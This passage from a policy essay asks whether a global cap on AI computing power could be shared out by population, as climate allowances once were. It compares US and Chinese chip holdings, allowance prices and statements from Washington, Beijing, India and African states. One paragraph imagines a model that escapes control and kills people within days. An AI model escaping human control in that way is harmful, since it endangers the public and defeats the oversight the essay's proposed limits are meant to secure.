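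China's surplus is much less secure, because it depends on what the treaty counts and how high the ceiling is. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, but many of them are weaker models. If the treaty counted chips instead of computing power, China would be one unit short. If governments halved the total, China would have 8.5 units, less than the 10 it uses. On an older estimate by Epoch AI, which gave China 15 per cent of the capacity in large chip clusters in May 2025, even a cut of one-eighth would leave it short.

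Estimates of Chinese capacity also differ widely. Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed with an H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview recorded in October 2026, Aqib Zakaria put China at about one million and the United States at more than thirty million. The American lead is thirty to one by his figures but about seven to one by Epoch AI's, apparently because he counted only Chinese-designed chips. Epoch AI also estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds.

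The table assigns each chip to the country where it is located, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that people elsewhere may be using it. Zakaria thought China could access almost a million more H100-equivalents in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and other nearby countries. The United Arab Emirates, with roughly 11 million people, would get 0.13 units, yet Epoch AI lists a campus planned there with American companies for 2030. Epoch very roughly estimates the campus at 20 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the whole world had in May 2026. Counting it against the Emirates' limit would stop the project. If the treaty counted chips by user instead, it would attribute most of the campus to American firms.

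### Buying the missing units

Suppose allowances cost $1 billion a unit each year. All 100 units would then cost $100 billion, about a tenth of the almost $1 trillion that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates the world will spend on data centres this year. The United States would pay about $68 billion, or $194 per resident, close to the $179 that CSE's scheme would have cost each American in 1991. India would earn $16 billion. America's biggest technology companies could afford the allowances at that price, since they are spending some $670 billion on compute this year.

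But there might not be enough units for sale. With the total frozen at present use, the surpluses in the table equal the shortfalls. To keep every American data centre running, the United States would have to buy all seven of China's spare units and every other spare unit in the world except the fraction that Britain needs. If China kept its units, American firms would have to shut down about a tenth of their capacity. China could also outbid them for India's spare units.

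### The American gap for carbon dioxide around 1990

Around 1990 the United States produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide with less than 5 per cent of its people. If global emissions had been capped at their level then, counted as 100 units, and divided equally per person, it would have received 4.7 units and been about 20 short. It was emitting roughly five times its equal share. For AI it holds seventeen times its share, and the gap is more than three times as large. In CSE's data, which include carbon dioxide from burning forests, the American share of emissions was only 14 per cent, which makes the 1990 gap about 10 units, a seventh of the AI gap.

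The burden would also fall on fewer countries. Under CSE's scheme, fifteen industrialised and oil-rich countries would have paid, so the United States had allies with the same complaint. In the AI table, the United States is almost the only buyer, and European governments would have little financial reason to resist equal shares.

### What makes agreement harder than for climate

Hardly any countries could use the allotments they would receive. Countries other than the United States and China would together hold 79 of the 100 units but have only about 18 per cent of the capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. When the Kyoto Protocol was agreed in 1997, every industrialised country had power stations it could run less or replace, so each could make some of the cuts. Under a per-capita limit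 on AI, the compulsory reductions would fall almost entirely on a few firms in the United States, which would have to ratify the treaty.

AI capacity also has military value. Nick Brown, the guest in the ChinaTalk interview, wants the United States to cut off China's supply of the machines that print advanced chips, so that it keeps its advantage into the 2030s. Equal shares would require the opposite, since they would entitle China to four times as much compute as the United States. A rich country that accepted this allotment could lose its lead over a military rival, whereas buying carbon allowances from China would have cost it money. It would also have trouble checking that China stayed within its limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that don't yet exist in a form governments could rely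 on.

Capacity is also growing too fast for a slow negotiation. By Stanford HAI's count, it has multiplied by 3.3 a year since 2022. If every country's capacity would keep growing at that rate without a limit, China would reach its 17 units in about five months and India its 17.8 in two years, after which both would need to buy allowances. China went from seller to buyer of carbon allowances over almost twenty years, long enough for its government to change its mind about the formula. If a compute treaty took seven years to come into force, as Kyoto did, its starting figures would be out of date for every country.

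### What makes it easier

A compute limit needs agreement from very few parties. The United States and China hold about 82 per cent of computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The two governments could limit most computing capacity without waiting for more than 190 states to agree.

That would help efforts to set a limit but weaken the case for equal shares. Rich countries wanted India in a climate treaty because its emissions were growing, which gave India some power to ask for something in return. An AI treaty between the United States and China could work for a while without India, even though India has the largest surplus in the table after the group of all others. India would gain bargaining power only by building enough AI capacity to matter, which would use up much of its surplus.

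The other advantage is that a catastrophe could strike the producers themselves. Climate damage arrives over decades, and much of it falls on poor countries that emitted little. A model that escaped control in Virginia could kill people in Virginia within days, so the American government has a selfish reason to limit AI even if nobody pays it. It is uncertain how much that reason would influence the government, because the 272 experts' ratings are consistent with competition pushing those responsible away from caution. Self-interest also gives the United States no reason to divide the limit by population. A government that fears an accident or a hostile model would want a ceiling on the most dangerous training runs everywhere, and that ceiling can be the same for China as for Luxembourg.

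## What the leading AI states have said and accepted

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed on any ceiling, so there was no total to divide among countries. Their statements, and those of the populous countries, still give some idea of what each would want from a ceiling.

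### What the United States has rejected and signed

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, also has him criticising "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk". A population-based limit on AI risk combines two of these, because existential risk is the reason for the limit and equity is the reason for dividing it by population.

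Kratsios instead proposed that American firms sell complete AI systems to allies and trading partners, who could then build "sovereign" AI industries on American technology. He repeated the rejection and the proposal in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as alone in pushing back at the UN, where most other governments called for cooperation.

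At home the administration relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company promises to control its models internally, have a team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The accord is voluntary, though the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

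Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if these steps became law, they would not create anything for countries to divide among themselves, because they concern how a company checks its models. A company that passed its audit could still double its computing power.

### The chip caps of January 2025

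The United States once divided AI capacity among countries through export law. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted them into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced American chips without a national cap. The rule kept those chips from China, Russia and about twenty other countries. Every other country, including India, was capped at roughly 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and US-certified companies could import more.

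Population played no part in the caps. India and Luxembourg were in the same group and had the same limit, which came to one chip for every 29,500 Indians and one for every 14 Luxembourgers. The rule gave small users a floor by not counting orders of up to about 1,700 chips against a cap, but that floor was also the same for large and small countries.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department complained that it burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The rule shows that an American government was willing to set national limits, provided they applied to other countries and it could choose who got what. The countries with caps did not have to ratify anything, because the United States controlled the supply. Such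 limits may not last, since this rule survived only four months even though it took no computing power from the United States.

The United States has since gone back to restricting China in particular. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same interim rule increased scrutiny of exports to several other countries (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country. If he follows through, Kratsios's customers may have trouble getting the capacity they were offered.

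### China's plan and its talks with Washington

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for risk assessments, common standards and more digital infrastructure in developing countries. It sets no limit on computing power or risk. At the Security Council debate that September, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN and noted that China had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. He promised developing countries 200 training programmes and attacked "decoupling" and technological barriers, by which he plainly meant American export controls.

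China followed this up in July 2026 by concluding AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). So far, China's idea of equity is about spreading technology, and China would benefit directly if the United States removed its barriers. But China would also have to stay under a shared limit.

The United States and China began official talks on AI in autumn 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the preparatory exchanges, held alongside trade consultations, as candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. According to CBS News' *Trump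 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's own statement called the talks an AI dialogue.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

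Trump had softened by the time he met Xi again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", explaining, "Problem is, it may be too super." He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had earlier said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

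VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side included the military understanding in a written statement. The climate talks depended on whether a text said "shall" or "should", but this understanding has no written text. The Chinese account is compatible with the understanding but more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

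In the same week that Trump promised guardrails with Xi, he told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are more compatible than they may seem, because he is prepared to discuss limits with the one country he regards as a serious competitor, but not in the forums where India, Nigeria and Pakistan have a vote.

### What India and other populous states asked for

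India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. One of the summit's seven themes was the democratisation of AI resources, meaning wider access to data, computing power and models. India had argued for shares of the atmosphere since 1991, but it did not build its summit around shares of any limit on AI.

Other developing countries made similar requests at the Security Council in 2025. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said developing countries must have the "capacity, access, and voice to shape AI governance". Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", much as CSE had complained of environmental colonialism, and wanted equitable access and support for African projects. Sierra Leone's foreign minister came closest to asking for a restriction. He wanted a global framework to limit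 the harm that a few powerful countries and companies could do, but he did not propose a way to measure or divide their power.

Only Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, used population in a calculation. He said Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. India similarly argues its climate case by comparing its share of the world's people with its share of past emissions. By Attaf's figure, equal shares per person would give Africa 18 of the 100 units in the earlier example. If it used one and sold the other 17 at $1 billion each, it would earn $17 billion a year. Attaf asked instead for investment in digital infrastructure and training, and for better regulation.

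A country without data centres could only sell an AI allowance, and it would have no buyer until a limit was set. These states lack chips, electricity and engineers, so it is sensible for them to ask for access, a say in the rules, and help paying for both. They may ask for a share of the limit once one exists, but their statements so far give no sign of it.

### The five climate explanations applied to AI

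The best single explanation of the climate record is that the states that would have had to pay refused to agree, and this explanation is stronger for AI. The United States would be almost alone in paying, and it would lose more than money. Bessent says the country "must stay ahead" and that the best defence against attacks using Chinese models is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

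The reluctance of potential supporters is probably stronger too, though there is less evidence for it. India and Zimbabwe demanded entitlements on the floor of the Kyoto conference, but no government appears to have done so for AI. India hesitated over a carbon ceiling that it might have reached after several decades, and it could outgrow an equal share of AI capacity in about two decades. However, India has not had to decide whether to accept such a limit on AI, and a firm offer of $16 billion a year might persuade it to.

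The principle of equal per-capita entitlements is easier to dispute for AI risk than it was for carbon, because nobody needs to create a risk of catastrophe to live. If everyone has an equal claim to be safe from other people's models, it follows more naturally that the same safety rule should apply everywhere than that India may create four times as much risk as the United States. Disagreement over the principle is therefore a stronger explanation for AI than for carbon, but it should still get little weight, since governments often made climate deals without agreeing on what was fair.

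Consensus is a weaker obstacle for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents met for about an hour. They did not need the approval of 190 other delegations. A treaty would still require the Senate's approval, but a president can make a political deal without it. This makes an agreement easier to reach, but not an agreement based on population. The consensus rule at Kyoto allowed India to hold up emissions trading, and India would have no such power over a deal between two presidents.

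Easier ways of getting cooperation have become much more important. Rich countries could not stop India from burning coal, but the United States can keep advanced chips out of a country without its consent, as the 2025 caps showed. Both powers can also offer inexpensive benefits, such as American export packages and Chinese training programmes. A government that wants chips has good reason to accept one of these offers before it asks for a share of a ceiling.

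### How population might still enter

China is the first reason to expect some population element. It would get four times as much as the United States under equal per-capita shares, and it has spent years telling developing countries that it wants a fairer system of AI governance. Supporting a population rule would be popular with many of its 28 partners.

But China would do better under rules that covered only itself and the United States. Equal per-person shares for the whole world would give it only 17 units. If the two states split their combined 82 units equally, each would get 41, and if they split them by population, China would get about 66 and the United States 16. So China might well cite its population in talks with Washington to argue that it should not get less than the United States, without wanting the same argument applied to India. It is more likely to demand parity between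 the two states. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since no Chinese official appears to have proposed either formula.

Shared danger could push in the same direction. Within two months, Trump went from reluctance about guardrails to announcing some, while technology outages in the United States led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A government frightened enough to want limits everywhere would need other governments to enforce them, and those governments could ask for something in return.

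They would most likely get a limited concession, such as a floor for small users. The Montreal Protocol's per-person threshold for CFCs is the obvious model. Suppose a treaty restricted national computing power but exempted each country's first 500 H100-equivalent chips per million people. That is about a fifth of the present world average. With roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, the numbers would be as follows.

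| | Exempt capacity | Present capacity |
|---|---|---|
| India | 740,000 | 320,000 |
| China | 705,000 | 2,000,000 |
| United States | 175,000 | 14,400,000 |

India could more than double its capacity before any limit applied to it. A country with twice India's population would have twice the exemption, so a treaty with this clause would contain a population-based rule in the sense used for the climate agreements. The floor would not require the United States to give up any chips or pay India anything, and the United States could present it as protecting its export customers.

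The floor would have to come with a separate rule about large training runs. By the estimate in the strictest treaty draft, 740,000 such chips could carry out a run at the draft's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 22 minutes. An exemption from the limit on total capacity therefore could not extend to the ban on dangerous runs, which would have to be the same for every country. Population would then determine only how much ordinary computing a country may do.

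### Why the leading states would probably refuse

The United States would gain little from even a small population rule. It already decides who may buy the best chips, and a floor written into a treaty would give India a right to capacity that Washington can now grant or withhold. American officials might well prefer to keep that discretion.

The two leading states could also ban the riskiest training runs without involving anyone else. Such a ban would not depend on population, because it would leave no allowance for India or any other country to claim a share of. Some of the Americans who most want limits are calling for measures that don't depend on population either. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

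A fixed floor would also soon be outdated. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, India would pass its 740,000 chips in about eight months and would then bargain for a higher number. The ozone precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because governments used a per-person figure only for chemicals they were phasing out, and nobody is planning to phase out AI.

Given this record, an equal per-capita AI limit that binds the United States seems very unlikely in the next ten years, perhaps one chance in fifty. If the United States and China sign a binding limit on national computing power, there might be about a one in ten chance that it gives population some smaller role, such as in setting a floor. These figures are rough inferences from what governments have said about other matters, because neither country has taken a public position on dividing AI limits by population.

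### Events that would change the forecast

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December 2026. If they publish their guardrails, the important detail will be whether they set a numerical limit for each country as a whole. A threshold for each training run doesn't divide a total among countries, but a cap on national capacity raises the question of why one country's cap is higher than another's. Even a cap based on past use would help advocates of population-based limits, because they would have a figure to object to, as India did at Kyoto.

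Population-based limits would matter more if the United States lost control of the chip supply. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, while Trump defends selling it older chips by arguing that it will otherwise make its own. If Chinese factories began to supply India, Indonesia or Nigeria in large quantities, Washington would need those governments' consent to any limit and would have to offer something in return. A sharp fall in the American share of computing power would also help the case for such limits, because the United States would have fewer units to buy and other rich countries would have to buy some too. In November 2026, however, the United States was moving to keep more of its companies' data centres at home.

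If a model running in a small country caused a disaster, the leading states would have a reason to bring every government into a treaty and perhaps to pay for it, but they could also respond by cutting off the supply of chips. A formal proposal from India or the African states in the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, asking for allowances in proportion to population, would be a clearer sign. It would not bind anybody, and the United States would almost certainly reject it, but it would show that the populous countries wanted a share of what the limits allow as well as access to the technology.
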